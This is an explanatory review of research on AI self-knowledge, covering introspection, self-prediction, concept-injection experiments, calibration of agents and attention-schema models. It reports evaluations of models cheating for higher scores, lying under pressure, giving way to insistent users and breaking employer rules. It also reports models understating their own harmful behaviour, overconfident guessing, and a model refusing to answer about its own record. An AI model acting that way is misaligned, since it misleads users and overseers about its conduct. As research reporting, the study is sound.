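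These are single cases, so they don't show how often written reasoning is false. The tracing method also captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, so a missing trace is weaker evidence than a visible one. Other researchers have found that models' written reasoning often omits something that influenced the answer. But those studies typically examine what a model mentions unprompted, and a model might be able to report an omitted influence if asked.

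### Predicting one's own behaviour

In September 2026, Blandfort and Pawar published the most thorough test of whether models can predict their own behaviour. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three frontier models of the time: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each frontier model with and without written reasoning and counted the two versions as separate models, for a total of twelve.

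The nine evaluations cover behaviour such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, cheating for a higher score and breaking an employer's rules. Each measures how often a model behaves a certain way under various conditions. The sycophancy evaluation, for example, measures how often the model abandons a correct answer in each exam subject when the user insists on a different one. The model has to predict these rates, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates.

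The table shows average correlations for different questions. For the last column, Blandfort and Pawar averaged the other models' predictions about themselves and used that average to predict the model under test.

| What the model receives | Asked about itself | Asked about capable AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
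| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 | +0.35 |

The other columns show that models did just as well when the question was not about them, so +0.24 by itself is not evidence of even modest self-knowledge. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of asking about the model itself runs from −0.10 to +0.03, so any real advantage is probably very small. The predictions also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as the behaviour of the model that made them (+0.27).

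Giving a model records of its own measured rates under other conditions helped somewhat, raising its average score to +0.19. But an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored +0.28 with the same records, and models used their own records no better than another model's. The most accurate predictor was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which correlated at +0.53 with the behaviour of the model under test.

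### Was there anything to know?

A low correlation can also mean that the measurements are too noisy for anyone to predict. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model on each evaluation, which is the correlation that a perfect predictor would achieve:

ceiling = √reliability

reliability = variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of sampling noise)

Suppose a model gives way on about 30% of questions, its true rate varies between subjects with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and each subject has 20 questions. Chance adds a standard deviation of about 10 points, so the reliability is 0.68 and even a perfect predictor would score only about 0.83. Blandfort and Pawar excluded cases with a reliability below 0.5. In the rest, models that saw the exact items typically reached 27% of the ceiling, which is the score a perfect predictor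 would get.

Models might also behave so similarly that there is little for each to know about itself in particular. If *r* is the correlation between a model's rates and the other models' average, and *c* is the ceiling, the share of predictable variation that is specific to the model is roughly

1 − (r / c)²

This share was only about 4% for accuracy on exam questions, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 97% in a test where the model works for an airline and customers press it to break the rules. The airline test therefore gave models plenty to know, but models shown the exact items scored only +0.11. That score is uncertain, because the test had seven scored conditions and the models saw only the start of each conversation.

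Frontier models did not predict their own behavior detectably better than smaller models. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, they scored 0.02 higher when predicting from a description, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a small gain in self-knowledge. Frontier models scored +0.36 with the exact items, compared with +0.32 for smaller models, but they did equally well when asked about AI agents in general. Several frontier models also never misbehaved in some of the agent tests, so there were no differences to predict.

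Asking models about themselves consistently lowered their predictions for harmful behaviour. Models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general, and sometimes denied that they would ever do it. A model that always answers 0% scores zero on this test whatever it knows, so some of the poor results could reflect reluctance to admit bad behaviour. In a separate trial on the smaller models, Blandfort and Pawar used a survey technique in which the model reports only how many behaviours on a list it would engage in, not which ones. This did not help, but asking which of two situations would produce more of the behaviour raised the score from +0.04 to +0.22.

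One result may be a trace of self-knowledge. Predictions made from the exact items contained a little information that the other models' average behaviour did not (a partial correlation of +0.12). Careful reading of the items could also explain this, so it is not clear evidence that models know themselves.

### Predicting a single answer

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had reached a more positive conclusion in *Looking Inward*, using an easier task. They recorded how a model would continue a short prompt, then asked it in a separate conversation about a property of that continuation. For example, if the model would continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji" and is asked for the second character, the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

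To test for introspection, they compared the model with an outside observer:

1. Train Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour.
2. Train GPT-4o, a more capable model from OpenAI, on the same number of questions about Llama's behaviour.
3. Ask both models about Llama's responses to new kinds of prompt.

Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More examples did not close the gap. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's responses, without asking it anything about itself. After this training, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

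These models therefore had information about themselves that an outsider with the same examples lacked. But before the special training, they did about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. Even after training, they could not predict the main character of a story they would write or the sentiment of a film review. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a user's hint or challenge would influence them. Llama was 74.5% accurate about itself, and GPT-4o was 76.5% accurate about Llama.

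Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out its answer and then identifies the property in that answer. It could do this for one word but not for a whole review. They acknowledge that the ability has no practical use so far, since anyone can find out how a model would respond to a prompt by giving it the prompt.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another objection. A model may seem to have privileged knowledge of itself only because similar models give similar answers, and a model is most similar to itself. The paper compared models' judgements about language and found that controlling for this similarity removed most of a model's apparent advantage in knowing itself.

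Blandfort and Pawar suggest why Binder's test gave better results than theirs. While a model works out a single answer, the answer's properties are present in the network, so training can connect a report to them, but how often the model gives way across hundreds of conversations is not present at any one moment. When they trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models learned to make narrow predictions. The training also changed the models' behaviour, so they were partly describing how they used to behave.

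### Reporting preferences learned in training

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) adapted the experiment in which people reported how they chose between homes. They invented decisions for 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. They gave each character random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to dislike high ceilings as to want them. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character but never showed the models the weights.

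They then asked the models, in separate conversations, how heavily they weighed each attribute. The reported weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that best fitted the models' actual choices. For the original models, which had not learned these preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models could not have arrived at their answers from common sense about flats or a general theory of AI assistants.

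Further training on correct reports raised the correlations to about 0.75 for characters whose weights were not among the examples, close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one study of people. It also improved the models' reports of preferences they had without any special training. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that this is introspection. Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to state the right weights, without their reports drawing on whatever produced the choices.

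To look for the connection, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models. They measured at intervals how closely the choices followed the intended weights and how closely the reports matched the choices. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, the correlations were:

| Point in training | Choices and intended weights | Reports and choices |
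|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately, although its training never included self-reports. In an earlier run with models of five sizes, all of them reached about 0.9 on choices, but only the largest began to recover any accuracy in its reports. Two smaller models' reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices.

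The reason may be where in the network the preferences are stored. A language model processes text through a series of layers, 64 in this case. In tests on individual characters, layer 38 contributed most to self-reports. It also contributed most to choices in models that reported accurately, but in the others layer 49 did. Preferences that take effect so late may not reach the part of the network that puts them into words. Atkinson and colleagues supported this idea by training only the early layers of a smaller model, which made its reports much more accurate.

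A Gemma model with 31 billion parameters learned to report accurately without this delay. When the researchers let the Qwen model reason in writing before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. So even at step 1,000, when its direct answers were poor, the model could reach at least some of the information by reasoning first.

### Detecting an inserted concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested introspection by altering a model's activations. He recorded the activations on text in capital letters and subtracted those on ordinary text, which left a pattern that represents the idea of capitals. He added such patterns to the model's activations while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. When he added the capitals pattern, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting.

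It reported this before writing anything that might have revealed the concept, so it could not have inferred the answer from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They were the most capable models in the study and generally did best, but Lindsey stresses that models still usually fail. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports no false alarms in later experiments on detecting injections, and links the ability mainly to the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

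In another test, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense. When asked about it, Claude called the word an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the activations from just before the word, Claude accepted it as intentional. This suggests that Claude uses its earlier internal states to judge whether it meant to write something.

It is less clear what a model detects when it notices an injection. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models often detected that something was wrong but could not identify the injected concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete ones such as "apple".

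Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, asked whether the models were detecting interference with their activations or just something unusual, since the two always occur together in Lindsey's design. They added a condition that left the activations unchanged but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these trials as injections too. The models still failed to distinguish prompt manipulation from injection when "the prompt was manipulated" was one of the possible answers.

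Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' activations. A simple classifier given only the input text did at least as well as the models, so success on this task did not require access to anything internal. When Singh and colleagues defined new labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label.

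Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, not that models lack it. They could not test the Claude models that Lindsey used, and they expect that training could teach a model to distinguish the two kinds of interference. Training can improve detection. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a model with only 7 billion parameters that learned to name injected concepts, including some absent from its training examples. A model can therefore acquire this ability without being especially capable in other ways.

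### Knowledge that a model does not report

Some inaccurate reports come from how developers have trained a model to answer. Lindsey found that some older Claude models were reluctant to take part in introspective exercises, and that versions trained not to refuse requests did better. Blandfort and Pawar found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused to answer one question about its own record unless its reasoning was switched on. Training can also make a report accurate without the model examining its own structure. For example, a model can correctly describe itself as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because its developers taught it to.

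Asking a model about its internal state can change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) asked eight small and medium-sized models to rate states such as their interest or focus from 0 to 9, and compared the ratings with readings from detectors that measure these states in the models' activations. Where the ratings and readings were significantly related, readings from before the question explained 2% of the variation in ratings, while readings from after it explained 13.6%. A question about the length of the previous reply moved the readings as much as a question about feelings did. Larger models were no more accurate at reporting their state from before the question.

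A model can also use information about itself that it never reports, such as whether a name is familiar to it. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude declines by default to answer questions about people, and that recognising a name switches off this default. When they artificially activated the signal for a known answer, Claude claimed that Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays chess. The signal imperfectly tracks what information Claude has, and it guides Claude's behaviour whether or not Claude can describe it.

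The failures described here are therefore good evidence that a model can be competent without being able to explain or predict itself in words. They are weaker evidence that it has no internal information about itself, and they don't show that such information would be useless.

Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. A model does not normally observe which experts it is using. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report this and other facts about their processing, and found that the training did not affect their capabilities. Lacking this sort of self-knowledge therefore seems to do a model little or no harm. But when a model writes a program, knowing that the program is probably wrong would be more useful than knowing which expert processed a word, because it would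 give the model a reason to test the program.

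## Does an AI agent do better when it knows what it can and cannot do?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line. It often has to decide whether to take on a job, abandon a failing attempt or ask for help. Researchers study the self-knowledge behind these decisions by asking agents how likely they are to succeed and then checking whether they do. An agent could be good at predicting its success and still be poor at predicting its dispositions, such as whether it would give in to an insistent user.

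### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's predictions of success can be accurate in two ways. They are calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds, so that it completes about 70% of the tasks it gives a 70% chance of success. They discriminate well if the agent gives higher probabilities to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail.

The usual measure of poor calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort *N* predictions into bins, such as 60–70%, and compare the average prediction in each bin with the actual success rate. If bin *b* contains *n*(*b*) predictions, then

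ECE = Σ [n(b) / N] × |success rate in b − average prediction in b|

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and uninformative predictions score 0.5.

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks:

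| Prediction | Completed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2 |
| 70% | 1 | 4 |

The agent predicts 80% success on average and achieves 40%, so it is overconfident by 40 percentage points. Its ECE is 0.5 × |0.6 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.2 − 0.7| = 0.40. Its AUROC is calculated by pairing each of the four successes with each of the six failures. The success has the higher prediction in 12 of the 24 pairs and ties in 10. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or about 0.71.

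If the agent had predicted 60% and 20% instead, its ECE would be zero and its AUROC would still be 0.71, because the tasks would be ranked in the same order. Predicting 40% every time would also give an ECE of zero, but the AUROC would be 0.5 and the predictions would not help in choosing between tasks.

### Contracts that an agent can decline

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured how much this knowledge helps. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A correct program earned $1, an incorrect one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. It could see how its earlier contracts had turned out, and it was warned that some were very hard.

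The researchers used 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They changed these sets slightly for two models released later. They ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable contracts, so half of all contracts were solvable.

Let *h* be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts, and *f* the share of unsolvable ones. Half the time the contract is solvable, and the model earns $1 if it accepts. The other half of the time, it loses $1 if it accepts. Its expected profit per contract is therefore

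0.5 × h × 1 + 0.5 × f × (−1) = 0.5 × (h − f)

A model that accepts every contract has *h* = *f* = 1 and earns nothing on average. A model that accepts all the solvable contracts and no others has *h* = 1 and *f* = 0, and earns 50 cents. A model that accepts 80% of the solvable contracts and 40% of the unsolvable ones earns 20 cents.

All the models were overconfident, and their average predictions stayed above 50% even after they had seen themselves fail about half the time. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and made a profit of about zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 had learned to accept only about half the time. Its profits rose, although it became no better at telling solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, mainly by accepting fewer contracts.

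These models could already tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones to some extent, but their overconfidence had stopped them from using this ability. A model without it, which declines contracts at random, has *h* = *f* and earns nothing. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to three quarters of the solvable contracts and a third of the unsolvable ones, and 70% to the rest. Accepting makes sense whenever the probability of success is above 50%, so a model that acts on these figures accepts everything and earns nothing. If it took only the contracts it rated at 90%, it would earn 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.33), or about 21 cents, and its AUROC would still be 0.71.

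Barkan and colleagues also found that the models acted quite consistently on their stated probabilities. Each model accepted contracts when its stated probability was above some cut-off and declined them when it was below. The models were also risk-averse, so a small fall in confidence made some of them decline many more contracts. Their choices were roughly rational given what they believed about themselves, so false beliefs were the main limit on their profits. GPT-4.1 earned about 50 cents less per contract than it would have with perfect knowledge of which tasks it could do.

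That loss depends on the terms of the experiment. If an agent can solve a share *s* of its contracts and each failure costs *C* dollars, an agent that accepts only the contracts it can solve earns (1 − *s*) × *C* more per contract offered than one that accepts everything. For an agent that can solve 95% of its contracts, the difference is 5 cents when a failure costs $1 and $1 when a failure costs $20. A very competent agent can therefore do well with little knowledge of its limits as long as each failure costs little.

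Every model could solve the same contracts, so the knowledge they lacked was about which programming tasks are hard for language models in general, not about how each model differed from the others.

### Are more capable models better judges of themselves?

In a simpler experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict their success on 1,140 programming tasks. Most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Claude models were better calibrated and seemed to make this distinction better, but GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. In the contract experiment, more capable models tended to learn more from failure, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The researchers had to switch off the models' written reasoning in both experiments, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting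 whether it would. The results may therefore understate how well models judge themselves when they can reason first.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared a large open model, GLM-5.2, with two small ones on 100 command-line tasks. The larger model was less overconfident:

| Model | Actual success | Overconfidence | Implied average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 86% |
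| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 77% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 80% |

The last column, which adds the first two, shows that all three models predicted success rates of around 80%. This suggests that GLM-5.2's predictions were more accurate largely because it succeeded more often. An agent that always predicts 80% becomes better calibrated as its success rate approaches 80%, even if it learns nothing about itself.

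### Recognising success and failure

To know when to stop, an agent has to judge how well its work is going. Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks of fixing faults in real software and asked them after every action to predict whether they would succeed. They expected the predictions to improve as the models got to know each task. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at the end than after their first action at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail.

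Agents also had trouble judging finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three agents attempt 100 harder software tasks, then gave each result to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it for the probability that the result was correct. Some of these reviewers were simply asked to check the work, and others were told to look for bugs first. The last two columns show the figure for ordinary review, followed by the figure for bug-hunting.

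| Model | Actual success | Predicted success, ordinary review | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

In one case, an agent had to make a library website display a missing identifier, and its one-line change failed. The ordinary reviewer had thought the change sensible and given it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer had noticed that another part of the code would still leave the identifier out, and gave it 25%.

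But the bug-hunting instruction made GPT-5.2-Codex more pessimistic without making it better at telling correct work from incorrect work. It lowered the model's predictions by 11 points for correct work and 12 points for incorrect work. It lowered the other two models' predictions more for incorrect work than for correct work, but with only 100 tasks, those differences could be due to chance.

All three models were slightly better at distinguishing successes from failures before starting than in an ordinary review of the finished work, though again the difference was not significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewing model more confident. Predictions made partway through were no more useful. Claude's confidence fell over the course of 97% of its attempts, but by about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. An agent that stopped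 whenever its confidence dropped would therefore abandon attempts that would have succeeded as well as ones that would have failed.

These reviewers could read the code but not the test results, so their job was harder than that of a programmer who can run the software. But many tasks outside programming have no tests to run.

Suvarna and colleagues measured how much an agent's success rate falls when it cannot tell which of its attempts worked. They had Qwen3.5-9B attempt each command-line task 32 times, then asked a model to choose the attempt most likely to be correct. Random choice would pick a correct attempt on 42% of tasks, and a perfect judge would do so on 85%. When Qwen chose among its own attempts, it picked a correct one on 54% of tasks, 31 points below a perfect judge. On one task from a harder set, Qwen succeeded in only one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes.

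This may reflect a lack of knowledge about the subject more than a lack of self-knowledge, as with KataGo and its ring of stones. When GLM-5.2 chose from the same attempts, it succeeded on 65% of tasks, presumably because it understands command-line work better.

### Guessing the answer to a factual question

Factual questions give a model a simple version of the choice between accepting a task and declining it, since it can answer or admit that it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models 3,000 such questions on subjects including law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's "hallucination rate" as

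wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a right one. The firm also calculates a net score, which is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, as a percentage of all questions.

In the results for autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, at 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% of questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 answered more questions correctly, at 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it answered another 22% wrongly, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Leaving aside partial answers, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 93% of the questions it answered right, and Claude about 76%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

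A model can also be the most capable overall and still guess most of the time. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 led the firm's general ranking in April and answered more questions correctly than any other model, but had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The ranking gives developers little reason to discourage guessing. The hallucination rate now counts for 5% of the general score, while the share of right answers on the same test counts for 10%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

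A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge. Artificial Analysis noted that the lowest rate on an earlier version of the test, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. A high rate doesn't prove a lack of self-knowledge either, since a model may have learned to guess even when it has some sign that it doesn't know the answer. Among OpenAI's models, the rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra with only a modest gain in correct answers, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Guessing therefore seems to be partly a habit that developers can change without teaching a model many more facts.

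### Teaching an agent to predict failure

If competence depended heavily on knowing one's limits, training an agent to predict its failures should also make it more successful. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, tested this with a small model that does simulated household chores by typing commands. At every step, the model stated its confidence *c* that the attempt would succeed. Along with other rewards, including one for completing the task, it received

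1 − (c − Y)²

where *Y* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. When the true probability of success is *p*, the average reward is

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when *c* = *p*. If an agent has a 20% chance of success, for example, it earns 0.84 on average by saying 20% and only 0.48 by saying 80%.

The model's ECE fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Much of this improvement came from learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, while only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. Discrimination in the first three steps improved less, from an AUROC of 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. The model got better at predicting which chores it would fail, but not at telling good and bad attempts at the same chore apart. Its success rate stayed at about 20%.

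Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained six models to decide whether to solve a problem themselves or delegate it to a stronger system. They first had each model attempt every problem five times to find out which ones it could solve. They then tried two methods of training:

- Imitation: the model learned to reproduce the correct decision, in some versions with an explanation.
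- Reinforcement learning: the model explained its reasoning and made a decision, and earned +1 if the decision was correct and −1 if it was not.

When models imitated the decisions alone, they kept on average only 34% of their performance in mathematics and 20% in science. One model increasingly made the decisions that had been right for its original abilities, even as those abilities declined. Reinforcement learning left average performance about the same or slightly higher. After reinforcement learning, one mid-sized model decided correctly on 88% of mathematics problems, compared with 79% after imitating a stronger model's explanations. The version trained by imitation chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and could solve 81.8%, but it often chose the wrong ones.

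These experiments are good evidence that skill at a given task can stay the same while self-assessment improves. But they measured skill by making the models attempt every task, and better self-assessment helps when an agent can choose which tasks to attempt. In Hathidara's experiment, the 10% of early steps at which the model was most confident led to success 49% of the time before training and 56–66% afterwards. An agent that acted only when it was this confident, and left the rest to someone else, would fail less often even if its skill at household tasks stayed the same.

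Asking for help also depends on knowing what kind of help is needed. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent may have low confidence because a task is difficult or because the request is vague. If someone asks for a shirt without giving a size or colour, the agent should ask a question, whatever its abilities. Matsnev had agents report their doubts about the request separately from their doubts about their next action, and ask for clarification when their doubts about the request passed a threshold. To test this, Matsnev removed important details from half of the tasks in two sets. On simulated chores, the agents' score for asking at the right times was 73% higher on average than when they reported a single level of confidence. Most of this improvement came from examining the request, which required little self-knowledge.

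### Can an external checker supply what the agent lacks?

The profit formula depends only on which contracts the agent takes, and a developer could choose them using a record of the agent's past predictions and results. In the example with predictions of 90% and 70%, the agent can solve only about 27% of the contracts it rates at 70%. A simple program that declined all of those contracts would raise the agent's profit from zero to 21 cents, even if the agent stayed as overconfident as before.

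Kaddour and colleagues found that a correction of this kind, fitted to past results, reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, far more than the bug-hunting instruction did. But the correction adjusts all predictions by one rule that keeps them in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination, for which a checker needs new information.

Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, looked for this information in records of how agents worked. When a language model writes, it calculates a probability for each word or part of a word. The researchers summarised how these probabilities changed during a task in 48 numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄₈, and trained a simple model to estimate the probability of success:

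1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + … + w₄₈x₄₈ + b)))

The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from past tasks with known results. The table compares the agents' stated confidence with the better of two versions of this checker.

| Questions | ECE, agent → checker | AUROC, agent → checker |
|---|---|---|
| Simple facts (SimpleQA) | 0.12 → 0.07 | 0.66 → 0.75 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.45 → 0.10 | 0.59 → 0.71 |
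| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 0.66 → 0.03 | 0.61 → 0.64 |

On the hardest questions, the checker almost eliminated the expected calibration error (ECE) but was only slightly better at identifying which answers were right. A checker could achieve a similar ECE just by learning how rarely the agent succeeds.

The checkers also worked less well on unfamiliar kinds of task. One trained on simple facts had an ECE of 0.30 on the science questions, three times that of a checker trained on those questions. Training on seven sets of questions helped. On an eighth set, of tasks for general assistants, the resulting checker had an ECE of 0.12, compared with 0.14 for one trained on that set, but it was worse at telling successes from failures.

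An external checker can be a more capable model. GLM-5.2 chose better among Qwen's attempts than Qwen did, but this gave a 65% success rate, compared with 73% when GLM-5.2 did the tasks itself. A stronger checker is therefore most useful when checking takes much less work than doing the task, or when no stronger system is available for the whole job. There may be no stronger model to check the most capable agents' work.

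Separate checkers may also miss information that the agent itself could learn to use. Yang and colleagues compared models trained to assess themselves with separate modules that judged what an unaltered model could solve. In mathematics, the self-assessing models scored 0.84 or more and the modules scored between 0.62 and 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect and both overestimating and underestimating what a model can solve lower the score. The gap was smaller in science.

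External checks can make up for much of what an agent doesn't know about its own abilities when similar tasks come up often and someone can find out which attempts succeeded. A company that handles thousands of routine software repairs has a record of which ones worked, and can also test each new repair before accepting it. A new research project, however, has few precedents, and its results may take months to check, so the agent or its supervisor has to decide whether the work is worth continuing before then.

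## Can an inaccurate self-model be useful?

An agent that has to judge its own chances of success needs some representation of itself, but that representation may not have to be accurate. Engineers often control a complicated machine with a simple model of it. Similarly, a self-model could be crude, or false in places, and still guide good decisions. The cautious form of this idea is that many errors in a self-model do no harm, and the bolder form is that some errors help.

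### A sketch of one's own attention

The neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposes that the brain has a crude model of its own attention. Sights, memories and thoughts compete for the brain's limited resources, and the brain attends to those whose signals win. In *The attention schema theory*, Graziano and Webb (2015) call the model an attention schema and argue that it helps the brain control this competition.

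They compare the attention schema to the body schema, the brain's model of the body's shape and position. If the body schema puts an arm in the wrong place, the person will miss what they reach for. In the same way, the attention schema has to track what attention is doing, but it can leave out neurons and competing signals because the brain doesn't need those details.

On this theory, the omission leads people to believe falsely that they have a non-physical awareness, because they find in themselves something that can mentally take hold of an apple or an idea but has no physical parts. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, call this a "caricature" of attention. Their account of consciousness is controversial, but researchers can test the claim about control separately by giving artificial agents an attention schema.

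Wilterson and Graziano trained a small neural network to play catch on a 10 × 10 pixel grid. A ball fell from top to bottom in ten steps, turning at an unpredictable point, and the network moved a paddle to meet it. Random black pixels hid the ball everywhere except inside a 3 × 3 "spotlight", which the network could also move. A second grid, the attention schema, showed where the spotlight was but nothing about the ball.

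In each ten-step game, the agent gained half a point for every step on which the ball was in the spotlight and lost half a point for every step on which it wasn't, so a perfect score was 5. After 150,000 training games, agents with the schema scored about 3.5, which means they kept the ball in the spotlight for about 8.5 steps. Agents trained without it scored about 0.4, or 5.4 steps. They could in principle have located the spotlight by looking for the patch without noise, and Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network or more training might have enabled them to do so.

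The second grid was always correct, so this experiment is evidence that a simple self-model can be useful, not that an inaccurate one can. *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema* (Piefke, Doerig and colleagues, 2024) allowed the schema to be wrong. In a similar game, the agent controlled a square in the second grid and did not have to make it follow the spotlight.

| Second grid | Tracking score (maximum 4) | Catching score (maximum 2) |
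|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the spotlight's position | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| Square that the agent moves itself | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| None | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent learned to move the square roughly in line with the spotlight, and did as well as an agent with a perfect copy. This was enough because the agent's view of the game already contained much of the information about where the spotlight was. A separate network could locate the spotlight 60% of the time from that view alone, and 81% of the time from the view and the square together. The square was most useful when half of the pixels were black. When all of them were black, the clear spotlight stood out and the agent hardly needed a schema. But Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each level of noise.

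A self-model may also help an agent deal with others. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained networks to classify pictures, and trained some to predict their own attention as well. The networks with this extra training became better at telling another network's real pattern of attention from a scrambled one, and their own patterns were easier for other networks to judge. Agents with an attention schema, a model of their own attention, also did better when two of them had to paint a scene together. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) had reported preliminary signs of a similar benefit in groups of agents.

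Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network also becomes simpler and more regular when it learns to predict itself. If so, a crude self-model can become more accurate without changing, because the network changes to fit it.

### When overrating oneself pays

The errors in Piefke's experiment did no harm, but they didn't help either. *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, by the political scientists Johnson and Fowler (2009), describes a case in which a false belief about oneself improves results. *Nature* published their model in 2011.

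Two contestants each decide whether to claim a prize worth *r*. If only one claims it, that contestant gets it at no cost. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost *c*, and the stronger one gets the prize. Each contestant misjudges the other's strength by an amount ε, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Each also adds a bias *k* to their own strength, and claims the prize if

own strength + k > rival's strength + error

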